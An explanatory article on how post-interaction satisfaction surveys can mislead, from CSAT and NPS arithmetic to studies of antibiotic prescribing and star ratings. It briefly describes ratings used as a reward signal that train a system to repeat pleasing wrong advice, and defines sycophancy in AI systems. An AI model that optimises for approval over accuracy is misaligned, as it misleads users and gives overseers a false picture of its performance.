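# Biases of Post-Interaction Customer Satisfaction Surveys

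## What does a post-interaction satisfaction survey measure?

A post-interaction survey is a short questionnaire that an organisation gives a customer at or soon after the end of a service contact, which is a single call, chat, email exchange or visit in which the customer seeks help. The person who helps the customer is called an agent, and software that does the same work is called an AI agent. The survey usually produces a customer satisfaction score (CSAT), which organisations use to judge staff and compare channels, such as phone and chat.

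Businesses routinely run such surveys, and some governments require them for their own services. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) applies to the federal bodies whose services reach the most people or affect them most. These bodies must run at least one survey for each service they have chosen to improve, and must submit the results every quarter for publication. The British government's guide *Measuring user satisfaction* requires online public services to publish their satisfaction data at least once a month.

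A satisfaction score is biased when it is consistently too high or too low as a measure of what the organisation wants to know. The bias may be small if the organisation only wants to know whether customers liked the contact. Many organisations also want to know whether customers got the right help, and a rating given seconds after a call is much weaker evidence of that.

### From the problem to the dashboard

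In an invented example, a customer's home broadband drops out every evening. She rings her provider, waits eight minutes and reaches a friendly agent, who has her restart the router. The connection comes back, she thanks him, and he closes the case. The real fault is a damaged cable in the street, which neither of them can see.

Suppose a recorded voice asks a caller to answer three questions at the end of a customer service call. *Post-Transaction Telephone Surveys*, a US government guide from 2013, gives typical ones: whether the representative provided the answer she needed (yes or no), how satisfied she is with the call overall (1 to 5), and how satisfied she is with the wait (1 to 5). She answers yes, 5 and 3. The provider's software files the answers under the agent's name, and by morning the 5 is part of a weekly figure on a manager's dashboard. The guide suggests using such results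 to coach individual staff and set performance goals.

A customer gave a 5 on the survey because the agent was kind and her internet was working when she answered. Her rating was an honest answer to the question as she understood it. The connection had failed again by nine o'clock that evening, but the 5 stays on the dashboard.

### Three scores from ten customers

CSAT comes from a question such as "Overall, how satisfied were you with your support experience today?" The survey company SurveyMonkey, in SurveyMonkey's *How to calculate CSAT without reporting a number you can’t defend*, gives the common formula for a five-point scale:

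CSAT = (number of 4s and 5s ÷ number of answers) × 100

Other organisations report the plain average of the ratings and call that CSAT too.

For the Net Promoter Score (NPS), customers instead rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company to friends and colleagues. In *Introducing the Net Promoter System*, Bain, a consultancy that shares the trademark, classifies customers who answer 9 or 10 as promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 as passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 as detractors.

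NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The customer effort score, or CES, concerns how hard the customer had to work. The original question, which de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel (2015), in *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention*, also used, was "How much effort did you personally have to put forth to handle your request?", on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), so that a low score was good. A newer version runs the other way. Customers say how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that "the company made it easy for me to handle my issue". CX Central's *Customer Effort Score* gives the result as a share:

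CES = (number of answers of 5 or above ÷ number of answers) × 100

InMoment's *How to calculate Customer Effort Score?* instead takes the average of the 1-to-7 answers.

Suppose ten customers answer all three questions, with the newer wording for effort.

| Customer | Satisfaction (1–5) | Would recommend (0–10) | Company made it easy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
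| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the ten customers gave a 4 or 5, so CSAT as a share is 80%. The ratings add up to 38, so CSAT as an average is 3.8 out of 5. Some dashboards rescale that average so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%, which gives (3.8 − 1) ÷ 4, or 70%. Four promoters and three detractors give an NPS of +10. The effort score is 70% as a share and 4.9 as an average. Customer 8 counts as satisfied under CSAT but as a detractor under NPS.

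Ranking teams by average rating can also give a different order from ranking them by their share of 4s and 5s. Suppose a second team's ten ratings are six 5s and four 3s. Its average is 4.2, above the first team's 3.8, but its share of 4s and 5s is only 60%, against the first team's 80%. SurveyMonkey reports that some teams leave neutral 3s out of the count, which would raise the second team's share to 100%.

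Published figures differ in the same way. The British government's dashboard for *Register to vote* showed 84% satisfaction for the week of 12 October 2026. That figure is the stretched average; 92 of the 105 answers, or 87.6%, were "satisfied" or "very satisfied". In the 1,375 evaluations of Dutch service firms that de Haan and colleagues analysed, average satisfaction was 5.14 out of 7, but only 48% of the ratings were a 6 or 7. The average willingness to recommend was 6.59 out of 10, and the NPS was −24.

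Studies differ on which form is more useful, but their findings need not conflict because they concern different outcomes. De Haan and colleagues asked customers two years later whether they had stayed with the firm, and found that the share of top-two ratings was the best single predictor across industries. The effort score alone had little or no predictive power. Morgan and Rego (2006), in *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, found that average satisfaction best predicted firms' business performance, and that the top-two share also predicted it well. Both studies concern customers' opinion of a whole company, and a score that predicts loyalty may still be a poor guide to whether an agent gave the right answer in a particular interaction.

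### What one number can mix

The agent's conduct, the solution, the product and the company's policy can each lower a rating after a support contact. A patient agent who replaces the same faulty kettle for the third time may get a 2 because the customer is unhappy with the kettle. An agent who correctly explains that the refund period ended last week may get a 1 because the customer is unhappy with the policy. Someone reading the dashboard could not tell these ratings from ones given for rudeness.

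Bain accepts that the causes of customers' feedback are spread across a company. It advises passing each customer's feedback to the employees most responsible for the experience, who may be service representatives, product designers or pricing executives. The NPS question makes it harder to identify those employees because it is about the company as a whole, even when customers receive it straight after a call.

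Asking separate questions about different aspects of a service helps. The US Department of Agriculture's *Conducting A-11 Survey*, a guide to the federal survey, lists seven dimensions for agencies to measure, including effectiveness, ease, efficiency and employee interaction. From the answers, a manager can see that customers liked the staff but did not get what they came for. The manager still cannot see whether the agency should have given it to them. *How good is your service?*, a 2015 British government design post, uses the example of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. It counts telling an applicant that they are not eligible as a completed transaction because the service did its job, even though few applicants will enjoy hearing it.

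### Resolution, closure and repeat contact

Resolution means the customer's problem is solved and stays solved. Closure means the contact has ended without anyone passing it on, whether or not the problem is solved. The broadband call reached closure but not resolution. A repeat contact is when the same customer returns about the same problem within a set time, for example if the broadband customer rings again the next day.

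Closure is easy to count because the organisation's own records show it as soon as the contact ends. Many contact centres also report first contact resolution, which ICMI's *First Contact Resolution and Customer Satisfaction* defines as the percentage of contacts resolved on the first interaction. For a call, the issue must be resolved before the customer hangs up. An agent recording the outcome at the end of the broadband call would have marked it as resolved.

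A count of repeat contacts catches some of these failures, but it misses customers who give up or move to another provider. It may also include calls about unrelated issues, as Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* points out. *Meeting user needs* (2017) reports that British government officials, unhappy with their own satisfaction metric, tried to measure a related idea called "failure demand". This is the psychologist John Seddon's term for demand that arises because an organisation failed to do something, or to do it right, for the customer. The officials found it very challenging to measure.

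Intercom, a software company, bills some closures as resolutions. It charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that this includes "assumed resolutions", which are closures in which the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The charge applies even if the customer left frustrated, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed the conversation over to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

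Its competitor Zendesk makes a finer distinction. Zendesk waits 72 hours for any follow-up, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI agent met the request. Cases that pass are "verified" resolutions, for which Zendesk charges; the rest are "contained" and free. In May 2026, though, Zendesk began counting contained cases in its headline resolution rate (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). For an AI agent with 40 verified and 20 contained cases out of 100 conversations, this raises the rate from 40% to 60% with no change in the service. Zendesk warned its clients to expect a rise and recalculated up to two years of past conversations using the new method. It also shows the two kinds separately.

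### What the customer can and cannot judge

The broadband customer could judge the courtesy, attention and waiting time on the call well. These are experience qualities, which a customer can judge at once. Whether the agent had found the real fault was what economists call a credence quality, one that a customer cannot readily judge at the time and has to take on trust.

Customers have to rely on trust for very different lengths of time. The customer found out about her router within hours. Someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years, and someone whose agent needlessly replaced a working part may never find out. A survey at the end of the contact therefore captures experience qualities directly, but it captures credence qualities only to the extent that the customer has guessed them correctly.

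As a result, advice about when to survey customers conflicts. *Post-Transaction Telephone Surveys* recommends surveying them immediately because their feedback is more accurate then than 24 hours later. *Measuring user satisfaction* says that a person claiming Carer's Allowance has not finished with the service until the decision arrives, and suggests also emailing them for their views then. OMB likewise wants an agency that runs only one survey to place it at or near the end of the service journey. Both recommendations can be right, because customers' memory of how the agent behaved fades during the same days in which they learn whether the answer was any good.

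### Random error and bias

Two kinds of error separate a reported score from the value the organisation is after:

reported score = true value + bias + random error

Random error comes from which customers happened to call and answer in a given week, and what mood they were in. It shrinks as ratings accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Suppose an agent would earn a 4 or 5 from 80% of customers in the long run and collects 25 ratings a month. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25), or 8 percentage points. An agent whose work has not changed could easily score 72% one month and 88% the next. With 2,500 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

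The *Register to vote* figures show how easily such noise can be mistaken for a real change. Satisfaction rose from 84% in the week of 12 October 2026 (105 answers) to 89% the following week (88 answers). The standard error of that difference, calculated from the published counts, is about 3.5 points, so the five-point rise could well be chance.

Collecting more responses does not reduce bias. Suppose 60% of all customers are satisfied, and satisfied customers answer the survey 20% of the time while dissatisfied ones answer 10% of the time. Out of every 100 customers, 12 satisfied and 4 dissatisfied ones reply, so the organisation reports 75% satisfaction. After a million contacts, the margin of error will be tiny, but the reported figure will still be about 75% instead of 60%.

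Bias in a satisfaction survey comes from what the customer is able to judge, who answers, and when and how the organisation asks. The broadband call is an example of the first. As an example of the second, the British government's online services used to ask for feedback on a page that users could reach only by completing the transaction, so people who got stuck never saw the question. *How good is your service?* called this "a good way to make our services look really good". On how the organisation asks, *Post-Transaction Telephone Surveys* warns that customers are less likely to be honest with a live interviewer, particularly if that is the agent they have just dealt with.

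How much these biases matter depends on what the organisation does with the score. A team that reads low ratings to find broken processes can tolerate a lot of bias, because someone can check each complaint. Bias matters more when the organisation ranks its agents, because most ratings sit near the top of the scale and small differences decide the order. It matters more again when pay depends on the result, or when a company compares its human agents with an AI agent to decide which should take the calls. It matters even more when developers use ratings as a reward signal, the number that a learning system is trained to maximise. The broadband customer's 5 would then train the system to give the next caller the same advice.

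## Why can a wrong answer earn a high rating?

The broadband customer gave a 5 to an agent who had misdiagnosed her problem. She had called because she could not diagnose it herself, so she was poorly placed to judge the agent's answer. Most people who ask for help are in the same position.

Suppose she also suspected the router, because restarting it had fixed an earlier outage, and the agent agreed with her. She could not check the diagnosis, so she went by other things. The answer matched what she already believed, it got her connection working, and the agent was friendly and delivered it well. The correct answer, that the fault was outside and an engineer could come on Thursday, would have contradicted her and left her without reliable broadband until then, so a rating of 3 would not have been surprising.

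A high rating is evidence of a right answer only if customers give high ratings to right answers more often than to wrong ones. For example, if an agent is right in 70 of 100 contacts, and customers who can check the answers give a 5 to 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the agent gets 63 + 6 = 69 fives, 91% of them for right answers. If customers cannot check and give a 5 to 80% of answers of either kind, the agent gets 56 + 24 = 80 fives, and 70% of them are for right answers, the same share as in all the agent's contacts. The score is higher in the second case, but a manager learns nothing about accuracy from it. If customers were hoping for the wrong answer, they may even give it a 5 more often than the right one, and a 5 is then weak evidence of a mistake.

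### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a person influences judgments of that person's particular qualities. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone assume that the person has other good qualities they know little about. In the strong form, liking changes their judgment even of qualities they can see for themselves. The weak form is enough to distort a support rating, because a customer who knows almost nothing about the diagnosis may assume that an agent they like got it right.

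Nisbett and Wilson tested the strong form of the halo effect on 118 students, who each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology teacher. He was warm and respectful of students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms about the same in both, so visual differences between the interviews don't explain the result.

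The students did not notice that liking the teacher had affected their other ratings. Most denied it, and those who saw the cold interview believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking about friendliness and knowledge in separate survey questions helps, but it does not remove this influence, because customers cannot correct for something they are unaware of.

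Other experiments come closer to a service contact. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports that people who expected a lecturer to be warm judged him a more effective teacher than people who expected him to be cold. Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017), in *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, measured perceived competence directly. They showed 1,377 American adults six photographs of a doctor alongside a scripted conversation, which was the same for everyone, and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one version, the doctor made eye contact, sat at the patient's level and looked concerned. In the other, the doctor looked away, kept a closed posture and stayed behind a barrier.

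Participants rated the warmer doctor as more competent, at 3.64 against 3.21 on a five-point scale, even though the added warmth gave them no medical information. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is a fair-sized effect. The gap in judged warmth was more than three times as large (3.73 against 2.28), so participants distinguished the two qualities. A white coat, the traditional sign of medical competence, made no difference.

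These participants viewed photographs online, and the two versions differed in every gesture at once, which exaggerates the contrast a real patient would see. *Explicitly implicit* describes an experiment with 318 patients at an American university hospital, in which an actor playing a doctor disclosed a medical error. The words were the same in each version, but patients who saw the more involved manner reported more trust, satisfaction and forgiveness.

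It can be reasonable for patients to infer competence from warmth. Kraft-Todd and colleagues cite research that links doctors' empathy to more accurate diagnosis and fewer errors, and a support agent who listens carefully probably finds the fault more often. The experiments remove that connection by keeping the script the same. On real calls, warmth may be a reasonable clue to competence that is still badly misleading in some cases, such as when a kind agent is wrong about a router.

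### Antibiotics for viral infections

Researchers can test whether wrong answers earn high ratings in real interactions only if someone outside the interaction knows the right answer. Doctor visits for colds and coughs provide many such cases. Viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics do not work on viruses, but many patients come hoping for an antibiotic. A doctor who prescribes one both agrees with the patient and gives them something to take away.

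In the best-known study, published in 2018, Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic analysed 8,437 visits by adults with respiratory infections to 85 doctors on a national American telemedicine service. According to HealthExec, a trade news site, 66.1% of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15.5% with some other drug and 18.3% with no prescription. Patients rated the doctor from 0 to 5 stars. Of the patients who got no prescription, 72.5% gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got another drug and 90.9% of those who got an antibiotic.

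The doctors' averages followed the same pattern. *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), a post on one of NEJM's blogs, gives the correlation between a doctor's prescribing rate and satisfaction score as 0.41, so prescribing rates account for about 17% of the variation in scores between doctors. But no doctor in the lower-prescribing half scored above the 75th percentile for satisfaction.

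The prescriptions behind the 66% figure were not necessarily all wrong, because some respiratory infections are bacterial and need an antibiotic, and Martinez's ratings do not show which prescriptions were justified. But the doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%, which is hard to explain by differences between their patients alone. The 66% figure is also old and comes from one commercial service. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* found that 34.6% of children's telemedicine visits at 694 American primary care clinics led to an antibiotic prescription.

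In a later study, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) included only adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection, and excluded visits with another diagnosis that might have justified an antibiotic. They write that antibiotics are never indicated for either condition. By that standard, all 7,074 antibiotic prescriptions among the 47,695 rated visits were wrong answers, and 97.7% of them earned five stars.

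A third study, by Charles Foster and colleagues, covered 12,842 children's visits, with star ratings given by parents. CIDRAP News' *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* reports the study's figures, which are adjusted for other differences between the visits.

| Study | Patients | Five stars, no prescription | Five stars, other drug | Five stars, antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez | Adults | 72.5% | 86% | 90.9% |
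| Foster | Children | 80.8% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Kambam | Adults | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

In all three studies, patients prescribed a drug other than an antibiotic gave higher ratings than patients prescribed nothing. This difference was 73% as large as the difference between an antibiotic and no prescription in Martinez, 64% in Foster and 60% in Kambam. So a good part of the higher ratings for antibiotics may come from patients valuing any prescription at all. That need not be poor judgment, since a cough medicine or nasal spray can relieve symptoms even though it does not cure the infection.

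Kambam's service, Included Health, trained its doctors to limit antibiotics, partly by role-playing how to explain a refusal. Its antibiotic prescribing rate was almost 75% below published telemedicine rates for upper respiratory infections and 50% below for bronchitis, yet over 95% of rated visits got five stars. CIDRAP News' *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* points out that the services in the earlier studies had no such programme. Doctors can evidently refuse most of these requests for antibiotics and keep excellent scores.

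It is less clear that the training weakened the link between antibiotics and high ratings. The gap in five-star ratings between patients given an antibiotic and those given no prescription is 18 percentage points in Martinez's figures and 5 in Kambam's, but the gap cannot be large in a service where nearly everyone gives five stars. Odds, the share of patients who give five stars divided by the share who do not, allow for this. In Kambam's figures, they are about 42 to 1 with an antibiotic and about 12 to 1 with no prescription, a ratio of 3.4. Martinez's figures give a similar ratio, 3.8. After adjusting for diagnosis, age, visit length and other factors, Kambam and colleagues put the odds ratio at 2.56 for an antibiotic and 1.55 for another drug.

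Differences this small may not mean much for patients' happiness when almost every visit gets five stars. But the low ratings were concentrated among visits with no prescription, which made up 23% of all visits and received 265 of the 396 one-star ratings, or 67%. Only 10 one-star ratings followed an antibiotic. A doctor at this service who worries about angry reviews is right to associate them with sending patients away without a prescription.

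Prescribing more antibiotics would raise a doctor's overall score only modestly. The median doctor at Included Health had 172 of these visits in the year and about 120 ratings, and chance alone typically moves a five-star share based on 120 ratings by 2 points. If the drug itself caused the whole gap in ratings, a doctor who gave antibiotics to 20 more patients in every 100, who would otherwise have got nothing, would gain about 1 point, or nearly 4 points on Martinez's figures. WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* notes that ratings of single visits on that service fed into each doctor's overall score, which gives doctors some reason to put effort where patients can see it.

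### Studies that found less

The broadest evidence against a simple "antibiotics please patients" rule comes from *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013), which followed adults with acute cough in 13 European countries and analysed 2,690 of them. After the consultation, patients recorded whether they had expected, hoped for or asked for an antibiotic. They also rated their satisfaction that day, before they knew how the illness would go, because ratings can change once people learn the outcome.

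About 95% of the patients who gave a rating were satisfied. Expecting an antibiotic, asking for one, or getting one made no clear difference to satisfaction. Only patients who had hoped for an antibiotic and did not get one were less satisfied (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.90). If 95% of comparable patients were satisfied, about 88% of these patients would be. The estimate is rough, since the interval ranges from a very large effect to a slight one.

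This result narrows the mechanism but does not refute it. Satisfaction depended on whether the answer matched what the patient wanted, not simply on receiving something. Patients who had not hoped for an antibiotic were no happier when they got one. The estimate for them suggested they were less happy, but it was too uncertain to rely on. Only 41% of patients in the study had hoped for an antibiotic, so a rule that all patients are happier with one would be wrong for most of them.

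Hoping for antibiotics was also a poor indicator of medical need. Patients who hoped for them were about as ill at the start as the others and recovered at about the same rate, with or without the drug. Doctors missed about half of the patients who had hoped for an antibiotic, and about a third of those they believed wanted one had not hoped for it. Yet after allowing for symptoms, the odds of a prescription were 12 times as high when the doctor believed the patient wanted an antibiotic. Some wrong answers are therefore attempts to please people who would have been just as satisfied without them.

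*Patient and Provider Perspectives on Pediatric Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Katz, Spencer and colleagues, 2021) found that parents' average satisfaction after in-person visits to a group of children's clinics in Tennessee was 93.4 out of 100, whether or not the child was prescribed an antibiotic. Katz and colleagues suggest that families who already know their doctor may react differently from strangers on a telemedicine service, which is plausible. But the study is very weak evidence either way. Only about 5% of the parents answered the survey, and only 14 of the rated visits involved an antibiotic, 12 of them in person. With so few, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points. It also included visits for any complaint, so many of the parents had no reason to want an antibiotic.

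Paediatricians were an exception in Foster's data. They prescribed antibiotics less often than other doctors on the same service (odds ratio 0.44) but were more likely to get five stars (odds ratio 1.50). Longer visits were also associated with better ratings when the doctor had not prescribed an antibiotic. Paediatricians may be better at explaining to parents why a child does not need the drug, or parents may trust specialists more. Either way, other factors can more than offset the effect of refusing an antibiotic on a doctor's rating. A 2018 review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, likewise found that patients were less satisfied when they expected antibiotics and did not get them, and that information and reassurance were associated with high satisfaction.

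### What the prescribing records can prove

The star-rating studies are observational, meaning that the researchers recorded which treatments doctors chose but did not assign them. Such data can show that antibiotics and high ratings are correlated across tens of thousands of visits, but not how much a different prescription would have changed a particular patient's rating.

The error could go in either direction. Doctors who prescribe freely may also be more agreeable in other ways, which would make the drug look more pleasing than it is. But if doctors give antibiotics mainly to patients who press for them, the patients who go without are the ones who cared least, and the records would understate how much a refusal disappoints a patient who wants the drug. Statistical adjustment helps with age, diagnosis and visit length, but these services didn't record what each patient had hoped for,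 which on Coenen's evidence matters most. Kambam and colleagues also had no rating for about 30% of visits, and Martinez's sample included only rated visits, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

A trial gives better evidence of cause because the researchers assign the treatment. NEJM describes an earlier trial that compared an immediate antibiotic prescription, a deferred one and none. Patients given the immediate prescription were significantly more likely to be very satisfied, although their illness followed the same course. This is the best reason to think that the antibiotic causes at least part of the gap in ratings. The trial does not show how large this effect is on a commercial service, where patients and doctors are strangers and a visit takes a few minutes.

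This evidence doesn't prove that doctors prescribe to get high ratings. A doctor may prescribe a drug because arguing with the patient takes time, or because the doctor mistakenly believes the patient needs it.

### Ratings compared with expert audits

Antibiotics are an unusually clear case. In most services, an expert has to review the work to find out whether the answer was right. In *Patients' global ratings of their health care are not associated* (2006), a team led by the physician John Chang reviewed the care of 236 frail older patients in two American health plans. The researchers checked each patient's care against standards for 22 conditions, mainly using medical records, and compared the result with the patient's overall rating of that care.

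Among 236 patients, ratings rose with how well doctors communicated but showed no significant link with technical quality. Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap* reports that patients rated their care an average of 8 out of 10, while their records showed that they had received the recommended care 55% of the time. The sample was small enough that a weak link could have gone undetected, and patients were rating about a year of care, not one visit. Still, a patient can hardly mark a doctor down for omitting a test that nobody mentioned. Chang concluded in RAND (2006) that assessing technical quality requires looking at medical records.

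Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found a similar gap in retirement advice in 2012. It graded 64 pieces of advice that real clients had sought from advisers they had chosen, using benchmarks it drew up with a panel of industry and consumer representatives. ASIC rated two pieces (3%) good, 58% adequate and 39% poor. InvestSMART reported that 86% of the clients called the advice good and 5% called it poor.

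If all 64 clients gave a rating, these percentages mean that about 25 received poor advice and about 9 did not call their advice good. Even if all 9 were among the 25, the other 16 called poor advice good. So at least about 64% of the poor advice earned a good rating.

ASIC and the clients were judging the advice by partly different criteria, since the advice ASIC rated poor had failed a legal requirement that the adviser have a reasonable basis for it. But many of the faults would have mattered to any client. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement. ASIC's commissioner, Peter Kell, was not surprised that clients had difficulty judging the advice, because people who understand personal finance are less likely to need a planner. Similarly, people who understand a problem are less likely to ring a help line about it.

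In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2013) studied when people fail to tell good financial advice from bad. They showed more than 1,200 Australians videos of actors playing financial advisers. On each of four topics, two advisers gave scripted advice of different quality, and participants chose which to follow. Most chose well overall, particularly on easy topics such as paying off debt. They had more trouble with share diversification and fund fees, and they tended to favour advisers who were younger or had a professional certificate.

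The order of the topics also mattered. An adviser who began with correct advice on an easy topic kept people's trust after giving wrong advice on a hard one. Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. The client can easily recognize good advice on an easy topic, and so forms a firm opinion of the adviser. Advice on a hard topic is ambiguous, so the client judges it by that opinion. The client decides the advice was probably good and then counts it as further evidence that the adviser is good, which means that even bad advice can strengthen a good reputation.

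An adviser can also get that good start by agreeing with the client. In the research described in the Center for Retirement Research's *Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?*, confirming the client's existing views, or just not contradicting them, was enough to win trust that survived later bad advice on hard topics. An AI system's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate is called sycophancy.

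### Billing and technical support

How far these findings apply to a call centre depends mostly on what the customer can check and how soon. If an agent's fix for a new printer doesn't work, the customer knows before the call ends. That wrong answer should earn a low rating, and the agent's charm is unlikely to hide the mistake for long.

A customer may be unable to tell whether an explanation of his bill is correct when he rates the agent. Suppose his monthly bill has risen by £15 because an introductory discount has ended, but he is sure the increase is a mistake. One agent correctly explains that the discount has ended and offers no credit. Another wrongly blames a system error, apologises and credits him £15. The second agent will probably get the higher rating for confirming the customer's belief and returning his money. The customer may not learn the truth until the next bill arrives,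 so an organisation will have trouble using the ratings to identify correct answers.

Colds also get better by themselves, which makes whatever the doctor prescribed look more effective than it is. Most broken equipment does not fix itself, so technical support should get fewer undeserved 5s for this reason. The exceptions are faults that come and go, like the one on the broadband customer's line.

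The size of the effect differs between settings even when the mechanism is the same. The gap in ratings between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got no prescription was 18 points on one telemedicine service and 5 on another, for similar complaints. These figures can't be used to estimate how much a wrongly granted refund would raise a phone company's survey ratings. Coenen's results suggest that the increase would depend on how many callers strongly wanted a refund before they called.

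## Do customers reward politeness and speed more than a solution?

In ordinary service contacts, customers reward an agent for working on their problem, sometimes more than for being warm. A customer who calls about a lost suitcase or a locked account can usually tell whether the agent is making progress, unlike a patient hoping for an antibiotic.

### Problem-solving at the airport

*Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness* (Marinova, Singh and Singh, 2018) analysed 102 interactions from the reality television series "Airline" in which a passenger brought an employee a problem, such as a missed flight or lost baggage. The series followed easyJet staff at two British airports and Southwest staff at two American ones.

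The researchers separated the sound from the picture and used the sound to count two kinds of words that employees said. "Solving work" covered 649 words that suggest competence or action, such as "because", "investigate" and "send". "Relational work" covered 264 words that suggest agreeableness or compassion, such as "sorry", "appreciate" and "help". Students rated how strongly each word conveyed its quality, so "investigate" counted for more than "send". The researchers then scored each segment of 20 to 60 seconds for both kinds of work, adjusting for how long the employee spoke.

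To measure satisfaction, six research assistants watched muted video of the customers in segments of five to ten seconds and judged how pleased the customers looked from their faces, posture and gestures. They judged the employees' smiles and gestures in a similar way. The satisfaction scores in this part of the study are therefore observers' judgments, not customers' survey answers.

Solving work was associated with higher satisfaction, and the association grew stronger as the conversation went on. For an employee who used an average amount of relational language, the estimated effect of solving work was about 0.1 in the first segment, too small to distinguish from zero, then 0.37 in the middle and 0.64 at the end. This makes sense because an employee starts by asking questions and only later offers a solution, such as a seat on another flight.

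This benefit disappeared when employees were very warm. At the end of the conversation, the effect of solving work was 1.54 for employees who used very little relational language and −0.25, again indistinguishable from zero, for those who used a great deal. The pattern was the same for smiles and other cheerful displays.

In a study by Marinova and colleagues, employees' warmth hurt satisfaction most when they were doing a lot of solving work, and may even have helped slightly when they were doing little. The researchers suggest that customers saw warmth during heavy solving work as a distraction from a job they wanted finished. Marinova's comment that "apologies don't move things forward", quoted in the University of Missouri's *Problem-solving, not relational work, leads to higher customer satisfaction, MU study finds* (2018), sounds as if warmth annoys customers when the agent is making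 no progress, but the paper's results are closer to the reverse.

The footage alone could not establish this. To make the programme, editors had cut each interaction to ten minutes or less, sometimes from three hours or more of filming. The word counts are also crude, since "because" counts as problem-solving even in "because that's our policy". Employees who used many words of one kind also tended to use many of the other, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

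A second study dealt with the last problem by experiment. Marinova and colleagues had 568 Americans who had recently flown listen to a conversation about a lost bag or a missed flight, and then rate their satisfaction as if they were the customer. The employee's lines contained much or little solving work and much or little relational work. The customer spoke the same words and accepted the same outcome every time. Adding up the published effects gives each version's satisfaction score relative to the version with little of either:

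| Employee's language | Lost bag | Missed flight |
|---|---|---|
| Little solving, little warmth | 0 | 0 |
| Little solving, much warmth | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Much solving, little warmth | +0.78 | +0.94 |
| Much solving, much warmth | +0.40 | +0.51 |

Warmth made no reliable difference to satisfaction when the employee did little to solve the problem, and lowered it when the employee did a lot. The employee had the same number of words in every version, so extra sympathy left less room for anything else. This may exaggerate the harm done by warmth, since a real agent can apologize and still explain every option.

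The experiment is good evidence against the idea that customers care mainly about politeness, but weaker evidence that they reward solutions. Participants gave higher ratings to an employee who sounded competent and offered options, even though the customer's outcome was always the same. An agent who sounds knowledgeable while making the wrong diagnosis could presumably get much of the same increase in ratings.

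### Reactions during a contact and ratings after it

A customer's expression may not match the rating they give. The expression reflects the last few seconds, while the rating covers the whole contact, including how it ended. A passenger may look miserable because she has missed her sister's wedding and still think the agent did everything possible. Some customers also control their expressions, smiling out of courtesy or continuing to frown because they hope for a better offer.

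Written conversations show a similar gap. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) compares the tone of customers' words with estimates of their satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. The two disagreed in 44% of conversations, nearly always because the tone was neutral or negative while the estimated satisfaction was high. In the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the estimate predicted their ratings better than tone did. Tone in text is not the same as a facial expression, but the result suggests that visible displeasure does not reliably indicate a low score.

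This difference does not explain the airport findings, because participants in the experiment gave ratings and the pattern was much the same. But they were rating a recording of somebody else's lost bag. Packard, Li and Berger (2024) used ratings from real customers in *When Language Matters*. For 185 calls to an online retailer, they compared the agent's language at each moment with how helpful the customer rated the agent at the end of the call. Two judges read each transcript and noted whether the agent had resolved the main issue, so that the analysis could control for it.

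Customers gave higher ratings when agents used warm language at the start and end of the call and analytical language, such as "diagnose" and "think", in the middle. Ratings were lower when agents used analytical language at the start. This suggests that "How are you today?" is a better opening than the more businesslike "How may I assist you?" When an agent times both kinds of language well, analytical language contributes somewhat more overall.

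Warmth at the end of a contact was associated with higher ratings at the retailer, but with less credit for problem-solving work at the airports. The most likely reason is the difference in setting. Many of the airport passengers were short of time and had a lot to lose, whereas the retailer's calls lasted about six minutes and concerned orders, shipping, returns and products. Nobody has compared the two settings directly, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be unwise to train a clothing shop's agents on advice drawn from the airport findings.

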